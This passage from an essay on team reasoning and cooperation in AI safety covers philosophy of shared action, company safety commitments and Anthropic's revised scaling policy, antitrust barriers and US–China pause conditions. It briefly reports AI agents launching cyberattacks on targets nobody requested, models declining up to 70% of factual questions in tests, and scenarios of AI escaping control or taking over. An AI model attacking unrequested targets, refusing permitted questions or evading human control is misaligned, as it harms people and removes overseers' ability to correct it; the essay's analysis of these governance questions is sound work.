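Team reasoning requires more of people when their interests conflict. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma between two AI companies, their payoffs add up to 20 if both are careful and 14 if only one is. Team reasoners who add up the payoffs would be careful, but each gives up the 2 extra units it could win by rushing alone, and does worst if the other isn't on the team. Theorists disagree about what people should do when they can't be sure the others are on the team. Bacharach allowed a member to choose the best plan given that some of the others may not reason as a team. Robert Sugden, another economist, puts more weight on being assured that they will.

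### What makes an activity shared

The philosopher Michael Bratman uses people's intentions to explain how acting as a team differs from acting side by side, as two strangers do when they happen to walk down the same street. On his account, if Ana and Ben are painting a house together, each intends that they paint it together, and each intends this to come about partly through the other's intention. Their plans have to fit together, which they don't yet if Ana insists on red and Ben on blue. Each is ready to adjust to the other and to help if needed, and all of this is common knowledge between them.

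Ana and Ben needn't have the same motive. Ana may want a new colour, while Ben only wants to get rid of the mould. An AI safety campaign can likewise be a shared activity for people who fear extinction and people who fear for their jobs, as long as neither group hides its purpose from the other.

If one person coerces or tricks another into a shared outcome, the two haven't acted as partners. In one of Bratman's examples, one person intends that the two of them go to New York together, and plans to achieve this by throwing the other into the boot of a car.

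Gold and Sugden (2007), in *Theories of Team Agency*, start from the reasoning that leads people to act, which they set out as premises and a conclusion about what to do. In Hi-Lo, the premises would be that Ana and Ben make up the group, that each reasons as a member and knows that the other does, and that both choosing A best serves the group's aim. The conclusion would be that each should choose A.

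Humanity meets neither set of conditions. Most people have no intentions about advanced AI that could fit with anyone else's, and nobody can assume that strangers are asking what "we" should do. Smaller groups can meet the conditions, such as the safety staff of several companies or the governments that sign a treaty. So "a team with humanity" describes a way of reasoning that a person can adopt, and perhaps a goal, more than a team that already exists.

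### Why considerate people may achieve more

Someone with a very thin conception of doing good may still have strong reasons to behave like a good teammate. *Considering Considerateness* (Schubert, Garfinkel and Cotton-Barratt, 2017) argues for this purely from consequences. It defines considerate people as those whose treatment of others is significantly guided by how those others would like to be treated, which includes being friendly, honest, reliable and modest. The direct effects are small, since being friendly may do little more than cheer somebody up for a while. But people's behaviour also affects their reputation and how much others trust each other. Someone who lies makes others expect more lies, and may encourage them to lie too.

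These effects grow when people belong to a close community doing important work, because each member's behaviour also affects the others' reputations. Suppose one safety group can raise an extra £20,000 by exaggerating its results, with a 5% chance of being found out. Exposure would cost the group £100,000 in donations and each of 40 similar groups £20,000. On average, the exaggeration gains the group £15,000 but costs the community as a whole a net £25,000.

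Schubert and colleagues add that the public already associates effective altruism with *consequentialism*, the view that only results ultimately matter, and suspects consequentialists of being callous and ready to break rules. Effective altruists therefore have to be unusually careful not to confirm the stereotype. The essay tentatively concludes that they should be much more considerate than ordinary morality requires, for example by volunteering the best arguments against their own views.

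Safety advocates have a further reason to be conciliatory if they want protection for people or animals that most of the world doesn't care much about. According to the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Why altruists should be cooperative*, altruists who needlessly antagonize others risk making their values a target for ill will and revenge.

Considerateness also has drawbacks. It takes time, it can reward people for making unreasonable demands, and it may mean not drawing attention to a neglected danger. Schubert and colleagues think it is sometimes right to be less friendly or helpful towards people who behave badly, preferably while telling them why. But they don't think bad behaviour is a good reason to lie to them, because everyone else would take the lie as a sign of how the liar generally behaves. An advocate who follows this advice can refuse to help a reckless AI company and criticise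 it harshly, but shouldn't misrepresent what it has done.

Urgency is the most important exception for AI. The benefits of a good reputation take time to build, so they matter less to someone who expects the decisive events within two years than to someone who expects them in thirty. But a bad reputation can do damage quickly, as OpenAI's directors learned in 2023 when their decision to dismiss Sam Altman was reversed within days.

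### Results, rules and virtue

Ngo argues that results, and even rules, are a poor guide for people with large-scale influence. He divides the history of effective altruism and AI safety into three waves. In the first, until about 2013, people were mostly working out ideas, and it helped to ask which act would have the largest effect. In the second, they began founding organisations and raising money. They then needed firm rules as well, because it is easy to see how a small lie might help. His extreme example of what happens without such rules is FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose collapse badly damaged effective altruism's reputation.

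In the present wave, these people influence laws and international politics. When a new company fails, the damage is usually bearable, but if somebody shapes AI regulation badly, the harm can be as large as the good they hoped to do. Rules help less here because politics has few bright lines, and a politician can do enormous damage through shady behaviour without clearly crossing one. Ngo concludes that people with this much influence need good character, by which he means doing the right things for the right reasons. Others will then want to work with them. He doesn't want people driven by guilt or "heroic responsibility" to be in charge of anything very sensitive.

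He uses environmentalism as a warning. He says environmentalists made climate change worse by blocking nuclear power, although they meant well and almost everyone found their aims reasonable. He imagines AI safety advocates making similar mistakes, for instance by restricting open-source AI, which would hold back research into how models work, or by centralising control of AI, which would make it easier for someone to seize power.

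It isn't clear that better character would have helped the environmentalists. One reader of Ngo's talk objected that "be virtuous" doesn't tell anyone what to do, and that the environmentalists had lacked some particular virtues rather than virtue in general. Another thought they should have paid more attention to consequences. Opponents of nuclear power presumably thought they were doing the right thing for good reasons, so sincerity didn't keep them from making a mistake. Being ready to admit mistakes might have helped, and so might listening to the people who would be harmed.

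Ngo's own proposal for AI regulation relies less on character. He describes one camp that fears AI will let small groups cause havoc and wants central control, and another that fears concentrated power and wants AI spread widely. He thinks both have a point. He would prefer a system with strong checks and balances that both camps can trust, closer to a constitution than to an agency that simply approves or vetoes new models.

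### Caution and loyalty

Grace thinks that asking for caution in AI development is cooperative with many AI researchers, including some who may be annoyed by it. She disagrees with safety advocates who have worried that calling for slower development would betray the researchers who build AI. Those researchers presumably don't want to destroy the world, and many already think AI is dangerous. The median respondent in a survey she cites put the chance of AI causing human extinction at 5–10%.

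She also denies that researchers have a moral right to endanger everyone else. If the cautious side must keep quiet while the other side builds whatever it wants, only one side is cooperating. The researchers may well retaliate against critics, but then critics who keep quiet should say that they fear punishment, not that speaking up would be dishonourable.

The argument extends to the rest of humanity, who far outnumber the people building AI and bear most of the risk, but it doesn't show that they would always want caution. The team includes people who are ill now and might live if AI produced a cure a few years sooner. Grace acknowledges that a delay could be very bad for the present generation. She also says the question would be harder if developers were confident that their AI was safe and their critics merely disagreed. Advocates of caution can say they are protecting people from a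 risk those people didn't choose, but they can't claim to know how everyone would weigh it.

### Deception, dissent and a team nobody joined

Suppose the staff of an AI company become convinced that only a worldwide halt to AI development can prevent a catastrophe, and that only a frightening accident will persuade the world to halt. They plan to fake the accident. If the lie worked, it would save everyone, including the people it deceived.

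On a thin conception, they should fake the accident if the odds are good enough. On Bratman's account, they would not be acting with the rest of humanity, because everyone else would be like the passenger in the boot, taken somewhere without taking part in the trip. The deception also removes a safeguard, because people who don't know about a plan can't point out that it rests on a mistake. If twenty groups each felt entitled to fake an accident to prevent a slightly different catastrophe, governments would soon stop believing reports of real accidents.

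Still, if the planners really knew that everyone would otherwise die, most of the people they deceived might be grateful. A rich conception on which honesty is very important, but not absolutely binding, could allow the lie. Even then, the planners would owe everyone the truth as soon as it was safe to tell. But the example depends mostly on the planners' certainty, and in practice people who want to deceive others to help them rarely have it.

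Open disagreement is much easier to reconcile with being on a team. A member who thinks the team is badly wrong can argue, refuse to do a harmful task, or resign and explain why. One reader of Ngo's talk rejected the idea of being on a team with the rest of humanity, and said that effective altruists should be ready to win power struggles if survival required it, for example by restraining open-source AI or centralising development. But a legislature can restrict open-source AI after a public debate, and people who lose the vote can try to repeal the law. This is hard on opponents, but no worse than what they face in most of politics. A power struggle that bypassed such procedures would be harder to reconcile with any kind of team.

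People can have reasons to act together without having agreed to. This is one reply to a sceptic who also points out that humanity never agreed to be a team. Strangers in a lifeboat, for example, should take turns bailing. If AI threatens everyone, people may be in a similar position, whether or not they have noticed.

However, the lifeboat gives each passenger a reason to do their own share, not a right to command the others. The main danger in talking about a team with humanity is that a small group can easily decide what "we" should do and present it as everybody's plan. Grace is irritated by loose uses of "we" for a similar reason. She notes that people who say it often mean the United States or the AI safety community, and then overlook what anyone else could do. A person who reasons on behalf of humanity is guessing at what the other members want, and should say so and ask them.

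### Who is on the team

Some people who work on AI may not regard human survival as the goal. *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), a guest essay in the online magazine AI Frontiers, accuses utilitarians of this. Utilitarians hold that the right act is the one that produces the most wellbeing, and the essay says that most of those in the industry count wellbeing equally whoever has it. If AIs could feel far more pleasure than humans from the same resources, utilitarianism would seem to recommend giving the AIs nearly everything. The essay cites a paper by Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom that describes a compromise in which such AIs get 99.99% of resources and humans get the rest.

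The essay imagines voters deciding to keep humans in control of society. A utilitarian at an AI company who thought this would waste an enormous amount of future happiness might release AIs that could take over, accepting some risk of human extinction. The essay doesn't claim that such utilitarians want humans to die out, but according to AI Frontiers, they are unlikely to "help team humanity" if they can't have both human survival and nearly all the possible wellbeing.

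This is a problem for anyone who assumes that all safety advocates are on the same side, but the evidence that it is common is weak. The essay relies on an estimate by Andrew Critch that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because AIs would be morally better. Much of its evidence about particular people is that they once shared a house with, or married, someone prominent in effective altruism, which shows very little about what they believe. The essay also suggests that the government might eventually block the influence of utilitarians at AI companies, but screening people for their moral philosophy would be hard to reconcile with defending democracy.

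Under the essay's preferred view, which it calls Eigenism, people should care about others in proportion to how closely they are connected. This would protect humans from being replaced by AIs that mean nothing to them. But it could give little weight to strangers in distant countries, and perhaps less to people who will live centuries from now.

Future people are also hard to treat as members of a team because they can't yet keep an agreement, object to a plan or share the work. But a team can work for people who aren't on it, as parents do for a baby, so future people's interests can still count. Letting anyone represent them without checks would be risky, since they will never be able to complain in time.

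AIs raise the opposite difficulty, because they can act but it is uncertain whether they have interests that matter. In *Being nicer than Clippy*, Joe Carlsmith considers how humans should treat AIs whose values differ from theirs. Clippy is an imaginary AI that wants only to make paperclips and kills everyone for materials. Carlsmith thinks people can be better than Clippy not only by wanting things other than paperclips but also by being *nice*, which means giving some weight to what others want simply because those others want it.

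He asks readers to imagine kind, law-abiding humans who love paperclips and fill their own garages with boxes of them. A liberal society leaves them alone, as it does stamp collectors, because having strange values is not by itself an offence. It would step in if they killed people or stole their property, which would break the rules that let people with different values live together.

Carlsmith argues that the same distinction should apply to AIs. If humans already share the world with intelligent AIs whose interests matter morally, it would be hard to justify excluding them from all influence merely because their values differ. He is also open to extending respect to AIs that aren't conscious. He tentatively suggests considering how sophisticated an AI's thinking is, how far it pursues its own goals, and whether it would have been a good cooperative partner in other circumstances. Giving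 AIs a stake in society might also leave them with less reason to fight it.

This largely answers the fear that compassion could be suicidal. On Carlsmith's view, an AI may not kill humans to make room for happier beings, however much happiness would result, just as a rich paperclip lover may not kill the neighbours for their garages. But he also considers paperclip lovers who lawfully grow richer and more numerous until they control most of the future. He thinks that turning nearly everything into paperclips would be a catastrophic waste, though a very different wrong from murder. Liberal rules alone would not prevent it, so people who want a future with love and beauty in it also have to compete for influence. Admitting AIs to the team could make that competition much harder to win.

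### Whether the team adds anything

A consequentialist can accept nearly all the practical advice so far and deny that it needs a new idea. If honesty and cooperation produce the best results, people who care only about results should be honest and cooperate. Schubert and colleagues use this reasoning to reach a demanding standard of behaviour. *Doing good together*, a guide from 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that helped to start effective altruism, warns against "single-player thinking" because people can do far more good by working together. Ngo himself says that at a large enough scale, only virtue leads to good consequences.

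Hayward replies with a story about Henry, a graduate who wants to do as much good as possible. Henry asks an organisation called Doing the Best We Can whether he should work for political reform. It tells him that reform would be wonderful but needs many people and will probably fail, so he should earn money and give it to charity. Then Henry realises that his most capable friends have had the same advice. Reform is unlikely largely because the people who would have worked for it were told it would probably fail.

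Suppose ten graduates can each either give to charity, which does 1 unit of good per person, or join a campaign, which does 100 units in total but only if all ten join. If each treats the others' choices as coin tosses, the chance that all nine others join is 1 in 512, so joining does about 0.2 units of good on average. They therefore all give to charity and do 10 units of good instead of 100, even though none of them was selfish or miscalculated.

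Berkey's defence was that effective altruists' principles already recommend political reform if it is the best option. But whether it is the best option for each graduate depends on what the others decide, and they are all using the same principles to decide. As Hayward points out, this is circular, because they would need to know what the principles recommend before they could work it out. Team reasoning avoids this problem by comparing what the ten could do together.

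If the graduates can talk to each other, consequentialist reasoning might still lead all ten to join. Joining is worth more than 1 unit to a graduate who thinks each of the others has at least about a 60% chance of joining, and a public meeting might make them all that confident. Hayward doubts that advice alone could achieve this, because the graduates would follow it only if they could already see that joining was rational. But this seems to overlook that hearing nine people promise to join is evidence about what they will do. So the two ways of reasoning differ most when people can't communicate or don't believe each other.

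It doesn't disappear even then, as the table shows.

| Situation | Judging each act by its expected results | Reasoning as a member of the team |
|---|---|---|
| A campaign needs everyone, and nobody knows who will join | Stay out unless the others are likely enough to join | Join, unless there is good evidence that too few others will |
| A campaign needs eight people, and ten have joined | Leave quietly and do something useful elsewhere | Stay and do a fair share, or ask the others who should leave |
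| A lie would help, and nobody is likely to discover it | Lie if the expected gain is large enough | Tell the truth, except perhaps in an extreme emergency |
| Voters reject a plan that would probably have helped them | Go around them if the harm to trust is small enough | Try to change their minds |

A consequentialist can dispute each row, for example by pointing out that leaving the campaign quietly might start an exodus, or that lies come out more often than liars expect. These considerations will often be enough reason to cooperate, but they always depend on the odds. Someone who cooperates only when the odds favour it is a less reliable partner than someone who cooperates by default, and other people can usually tell the difference after a while.

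Team reasoning has the opposite weakness. A graduate who joins the campaign out of loyalty when only three others have joined achieves nothing and gives up the chance to make a useful donation. Hayward therefore accepts both kinds of reasons, and thinks neither always outweighs the other. When other people plainly won't cooperate, because of "immorality, stupidity or sheer pig-headedness", a person should do whatever will help most given how those people will behave.

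His solution is to change the circumstances so that the two kinds of reasons support the same action. If people cooperate by default, and everyone knows it, then joining in is both the team's best plan and each member's best choice. He thinks this takes organisations that bring people together, a habit of solidarity like that of trade unionists, and penalties for members who drop out because they calculate that they could do more good elsewhere. Such solidarity requires members not to calculate for themselves, at least some of the time. This makes a team more dependable when its plan is good, but it also makes the team slower to notice a bad plan.

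## What cooperation between AI companies requires

Rival companies can't count on solidarity, because their managers answer to investors and compete for the same customers and staff. For the companies to hold back together, each needs good reason to believe the others are holding back too.

Suppose two companies want to delay any model that could help an amateur make a biological weapon until it has strong safeguards. They need a shared *trigger*, an observation that starts the delay, such as a score on a particular test. If one company relies on a written exam and the other on a year of laboratory trials, one may stop many months before the other. They also need a way to check on each other, because either could keep training in secret. There has to be a penalty for breaking the promise, such as a fine, a lost contract or public disgrace. The law also has to let them discuss the arrangement.

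### Why competition law gets in the way

Competition law, which Americans call antitrust law, is meant to stop rivals from agreeing not to compete. In the United States, the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts usually condemn a deal among competitors to fix prices or limit output without considering whether it had any benefits. Companies that make such deals face fines, their customers can sue for three times their losses, and executives can go to prison. If the leading AI companies agreed to release no stronger model for six months, a court might well treat the agreement as a deal to limit output.

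AI companies that agree to limit competition may break antitrust law even if their motive is safety. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's defence of its ban on competitive bidding. The society had argued that price competition led to shoddy and dangerous work, but the law doesn't allow competitors to argue that competition itself is harmful.

Antitrust law still allows any AI company to pause alone or publish its safety methods. Rivals can usually agree on a common test or warn each other about a dangerous flaw, as long as they don't use the meetings to swap business plans. Discussing the pace of development is legally riskier, because a release date is both a safety decision and a commercial one. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, his September 2026 call for slower development, Amodei describes some of the most useful coordination as "legally challenging" and says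 it will need government support. Sam Altman said that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an antitrust exemption before addressing safety (ABC News, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, 2026). Both may be right, since a company can improve its own safeguards without permission but may need it to agree with competitors on a limit to the pace of development.

In July 2026, Senators Banks and Schiff backed a bill to create a narrow exemption for AI companies that share information about threats (Mills, 2026, *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*). The exemption would make it easier to share warnings, but it might not cover an agreement to slow down.

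Some critics don't trust the companies even that much. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse". Amodei's essay gives them some grounds for suspicion, since he writes that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which is what a company in the lead would want. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was ahead when its chief executive proposed slowing down. The delay would hurt customers and any smaller company that might have caught up in those six months.

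Amodei may be sincere, and the delay may be worth its downsides, but it would be better if someone other than the companies set the terms. A government could require the delay by law, so the rivals would not need an agreement. Or it could exempt agreements about tests and release conditions, but not prices, from antitrust law for a limited period, with an official present at the discussions.

### OpenAI's promise to step aside

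OpenAI said in its 2018 charter that it was worried the last stage of AGI development would become a race without time for precautions. It said that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, it would stop competing with the project and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

This was an ambitious promise. A company that intends to help the winner has little reason to cut its own precautions to win. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* later cited the clause as one way the company's structure aligned its incentives with a good outcome.

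But OpenAI would have decided whether a rival shared its values, was careful enough and was likely to succeed, and it could have answered any of these questions in its own favour. The charter left the details to "case-by-case agreements" and did not assign an outsider to check OpenAI's decisions. It also said that OpenAI had to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities, which is in tension with the possibility that it might have to step aside.

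OpenAI never announced that a rival had met the condition. In April 2026 it issued new principles without the promise (Euronews, 2026). That month Altman had written that AGI has a "ring of power" that makes people do crazy things, and that the answer was to share the technology so that nobody has the ring. This may be why OpenAI dropped the promise, which would have had it help a single project reach AGI first. The timing was still convenient for OpenAI. By September, Karpf could describe Anthropic, which advertises its caution, as beating OpenAI at its own game, and if the promise had still been in force, OpenAI would have had to explain why it didn't apply.

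### Published frameworks and shared tests

Sixteen companies, including China's Zhipu AI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in February 2025, and to state in it what level of risk would be intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the model's risk below that level.

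Each company chose its own thresholds, so they had no shared trigger for pausing, even though the commitment reads like a joint promise to pause. Nobody had the power to inspect the companies or penalise a breach. Outsiders could at least see whether a company had published a framework, but that did not show whether the company would pause when it reached a threshold. Companies did fairly well at publishing frameworks. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, count eleven companies besides Anthropic that have adopted frameworks similar to its own.

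The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, gives rivals a regular place to talk. Its members compare safety practices and pay for outside research, and in 2025 they agreed to share information about vulnerabilities and threats. Competition law restricts these kinds of cooperation least. The members have not promised one another to slow down, and the Forum has no power to inspect them.

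In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on models the other had already released, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed, and both published their results in August. Anthropic found that two of OpenAI's models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, were too willing to help with simulated misuse, including requests about biological weapons. OpenAI found that Anthropic's models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in some tests of factual accuracy, while OpenAI's own reasoning models declined far less often but made more mistakes.

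Anthropic and OpenAI each let the other look for faults in its products and publish them, which is rare in any industry. But the exercise did not cover unreleased models, which a company would use if it wanted to cheat on an agreement to slow down. Neither company had promised to withdraw a model if the other found something alarming. The arrangement also depended on goodwill. That same August, Anthropic accused OpenAI of breaking its terms of service and cut off OpenAI's general access to its models, though Anthropic said it would still allow access for safety tests.

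### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic made the best-known promise to hold back regardless of what other companies did. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, tied each level of dangerous ability to a set of safeguards. For example, if a model could help people make biological weapons, the company needed stronger protections against misuse and theft. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, under which the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety work fell behind.

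Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) lists several changes the company made to the policy before it gave up that promise. In October 2024 it replaced tests chosen in advance with a more general duty to show that a model was far from the danger threshold. It also lengthened the interval between full assessments from three months to six. In May 2025, the same month it put its third level of security into force, it decided that this level need not withstand sophisticated insiders. It reasoned that someone who wanted a weapon would be more likely to trick a public model than to steal one. That may be correct, but a company that writes, interprets and amends its own promise can always make the promise fit what it wants to do.

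Anthropic made a large change to its policy on 24 February 2026, with version 3.0. The old policy required Anthropic to keep the risk from its own models acceptably low, even if nobody else did the same. The new one separates the plans Anthropic expects to carry out regardless of competitors from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone. In place of the old promise, Anthropic took on new disclosure duties. It publishes safety goals and grades its own progress, and it reports on the risks of its models every three to six months. In some circumstances, outside experts must review those reports.

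Anthropic (2026) explained that the triggers had turned out much vaguer than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial, but more powerful models were available by the time the trial ended. Governments had also moved more slowly than it had hoped. Some of the later safeguards might also be impossible for one company to provide alone. According to a RAND report that Anthropic cites, security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic says it could have defined the later safeguards to be easy to meet, but that this would have defeated the purpose.

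These reasons rest on the argument that if one developer pauses while others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace, and the developer that paused can no longer do safety research on the best models. The company also mentioned "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider, quoted in Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*.

### A broken promise or an honest revision

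In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi writes that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its word. Some concluded that no AI company's safety commitments are worth anything. They ask why anyone else should make such a commitment if Anthropic can't.

In a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Anthropic insider wrote that the company had always been able to revise its scaling policy, and had stated in the policy that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. The insider admitted that people had easily got the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. One reader commented that employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy did bind the company in this way.

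If both are right, the promise was conditional in writing but unconditional in conversation. Anthropic got credit for the unconditional version, perhaps including from people who joined the company because of it. A company that described the promise as conditional from the start would have gained less trust in 2023, but it would also have had less to lose in 2026.

The case is weaker evidence about how companies behave under pressure than critics sometimes suggest. Anthropic says it had not yet faced the situation it feared, in which it would have to stop while others raced ahead. It saw that it would not want to keep the promise and withdrew it beforehand, which is more honest than leaving it in place and breaking it later. But no rival had to respond to a real pause, so nobody learned whether any would have followed.

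The promise did have effects while it was easy to keep. Anthropic built better filters against weapons-related requests to comply with it, at what it calls reasonable cost. Within months OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks, and California, New York and the European Union later began to require companies to publish them. Other pressures may have contributed, but one company's promise can apparently help to spread precautions that are easy to adopt. When a precaution puts a company at a disadvantage, a promise does not remove the incentive to skip it. In the earlier payoff example, a company that is careful alone gets 2 units when it could have had 4 by rushing, and those payoffs stay the same under a policy that its own board can amend.

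### What the revised policy still requires

Anthropic did not drop every promise to delay. An appendix to the policy makes some delays depend on what competitors do.

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| No competitor will soon have a highly capable model, and Anthropic has one or is about to | Delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
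| All competitors with such a model, or close to one, have strong safety measures | Match or exceed their measures, and delay if necessary |
| A competitor adopts a better safeguard that would cost Anthropic no more | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| A close competitor has weak safety measures | Nothing specific |

The last row is not in the appendix but follows from the other rows, and describes the situation people worry about most. A single reckless competitor is enough to release Anthropic from the duty to delay. Since April 2026 the policy has included a statement that the company would "strongly consider pausing" even in cases the appendix doesn't cover, but this only expresses an attitude, so it is hard to hold the company to it.

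The trigger is also hard to define. A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress and the acceleration looks likely to continue. Doubling is a steep requirement, since a year that would normally make AI training nine times as effective would have to make it 81 times as effective. In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that a steady overall pace would not count, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI tools. It conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Two months later Amodei wrote that AI had begun to help build its successors across the industry, including at Anthropic. With such an unclear threshold, even a company that fully intends to keep its promise may not know when to start.

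The policy is unusually explicit about marginal reasoning. Anthropic may go ahead with a risky model partly because competitors' models pose similar risks anyway. It must then publish how its models compare with theirs and what it has done to encourage regulation. When the argument plays a major role in the decision, Anthropic's board and the separate trust that helps oversee the company must both approve the risk report. Making the argument publicly is much better than making it in private. Still, two companies could each justify their own risks by pointing to the other's, like the job applicants in the earlier example who all say that somebody else would take the work.

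### Pausing if everyone else does

A *conditional commitment* is a promise to act if others do the same. In 2026, protesters demanded that the head of each AI company agree to pause development if all the others did, which is a much smaller request than asking any of them to stop alone.

In the prisoner's dilemma version of the payoff example, a company that pauses alone risks getting 2 when it could have had 4. A company that promises to pause only if its rival does avoids this risk. If the rival makes the same promise, both pause and the company gets 10. Otherwise both rush and it gets 4, as it would have done anyway. The rival can't get the 12 for rushing alone by refusing to promise, because then neither company pauses.

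The rival could still make the promise and cheat. Suppose the honest company has a probability c of catching this at once and going back to rushing. Cheating is then worth 4c + 12(1 − c) on average, which is less than 10 if c is above one quarter. With these numbers, fairly poor monitoring would deter cheating. Monitoring would have to be better if winning were worth more, or if a cheat could build a lead before anyone noticed.

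A conditional promise can also be useful before anyone pauses. Companies often say that they would slow down but their competitors never would. If all the chief executives publicly said they would pause together, none of them could use that excuse, and each would have more reason to think the others might pause.

A company's promise to pause if everyone else does can easily be empty. A chief executive who is sure that somebody will refuse can make it without expecting to have to pause. The promise may also leave unclear whether "everyone" means four American companies or every laboratory in the world, and whether "pause" means ending all training or only releasing nothing new. Even with clear terms, no company will stop if each one waits for proof that the others have stopped first.

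When a company promises to pause if others do, a more demanding condition makes the promise safer for that company but is less likely to be met. If six companies each have an independent 80% chance of agreeing to pause, all six will agree only about 26% of the time. If only four had to agree, the pause would begin about 90% of the time, though one or two companies might still be racing. The four might accept that if the others were far behind, but not if one of them was in the lead. A conditional promise therefore means more if it names the companies that have to join, the work that has to stop and the people who will check.

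### The companies' positions in late 2026

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours of one another on 12 September 2026. Amodei's essay of that day gave two reasons for slowing down. AI was speeding up its own development, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had launched cyberattacks on targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He wanted every frontier company to act as if the incident had happened at its own company. An accident that everyone can see may work better than a disputed test score as a shared trigger for slowing down, but companies that wait for one will act only after something has gone wrong.

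The most concrete result is Anthropic's commitment to give outside evaluators the same kind of access as its employees, with offices, badges and company laptops, so that they could report incidents and verify that the company kept its safety promises. Altman called this a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same. Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators. They can look at how a company trains its models, which OpenAI and Anthropic could not do in their 2025 exchange. They might also ease the legal problem, because rivals could learn whether a promise was being kept without showing each other their plans. But they can only report what they find, and a company that invites them in voluntarily could presumably ask them to leave.

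AI companies' promises about the pace of development are still vague. On 29 September, six companies joined President Trump in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Anthropic and OpenAI also had money at stake, because both were preparing to sell shares to the public, though OpenAI said it would wait until after 2026 while it continued its safety work.

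Amodei now wants legislation that would require audits and embedded evaluators and limit how fast AI may improve itself. Such a law could give American companies a common trigger, outside checks and penalties, so they would not need to negotiate the pace among themselves, but it would not bind companies in China. In November Amodei called pausing "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. On 6 December he said that the United States should pause only as part of a global move that included China. *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) adds that the freeze would have to be verifiable. Amodei put the chances of China joining at "very low" but said "we should try", according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does too* (2026). The companies can't meet that condition by agreeing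 among themselves, because it depends on what the American and Chinese governments are willing to do.

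## What cooperation between states requires

Amodei's conditions for a pause are that China joins it and that somebody can verify it, which leaves the decision to governments. They face the same problem as the companies, but it is harder for them because no court can punish a great power for breaking a promise. Many people also doubt that rival states should try to hold back together, and think the world would be safer if one side got far enough ahead.

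### Leading or holding back

Amodei makes the best-known case for getting ahead in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024). It describes an "entente" strategy, in a passage that the physicist Max Tegmark quotes in *The Hopium Wars*. Under this strategy, a coalition of democratic countries gains "a clear advantage (even just a temporary one)" over its rivals in powerful AI by "securing its supply chain, scaling quickly" and keeping chips and chip-making equipment from its adversaries. The coalition then uses AI to become militarily superior, and offers a share of AI's benefits to countries that support it. Eventually, even its worst adversaries are better off if they "give up competing with democracies" than if they fight. Amodei hoped for an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the moment when the Soviet Union collapsed.

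He saw no strong reason to expect AI to favour democracy by itself. It helps whoever uses it, and it is especially good at propaganda and surveillance, which autocrats rely on. If so, a race that ends in a tie could leave some governments able to make their rule permanent. In January 2026, according to The Decoder, he added that democracies should use AI only in ways that don't make them more like their autocratic adversaries.

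The strategy works only if the leading side can control what it builds. Tegmark thinks it can't, because he expects AGI to arrive before anyone knows how to control it. His whole argument depends on this premise. Forecasts of AGI had moved from decades to years away, while most alignment work had only trained models not to say bad things, which may not remove harmful goals. In an arms race, he writes, the winner ends up better off than the loser, but in a "suicide race" both sides lose massively if either one finishes. He challenged anyone who disagreed to publish a plan for controlling AGI. Amodei accepts that AI could escape control, so the two differ over how likely that is.

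Tegmark proposes that each country set safety standards for AI, as countries already do for drugs and aircraft. Companies could sell any "tool AI" that met the standards. AGI would not be allowed until its developers could quantify the risk, as the makers of jet engines must. He expects governments to adopt such standards out of self-interest and harmonise them later, so the plan doesn't have to begin with a treaty.

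But a country's own standards don't protect it from a foreign AGI. A government that agrees with Tegmark that the AGI race is suicidal gains nothing by joining it, but still loses everything if a rival builds AGI. It therefore needs a way to stop the rival or to be sure that the rival has stopped. One of Tegmark's readers similarly argued that the best strategy is to reach an agreement, not just to refuse to race.

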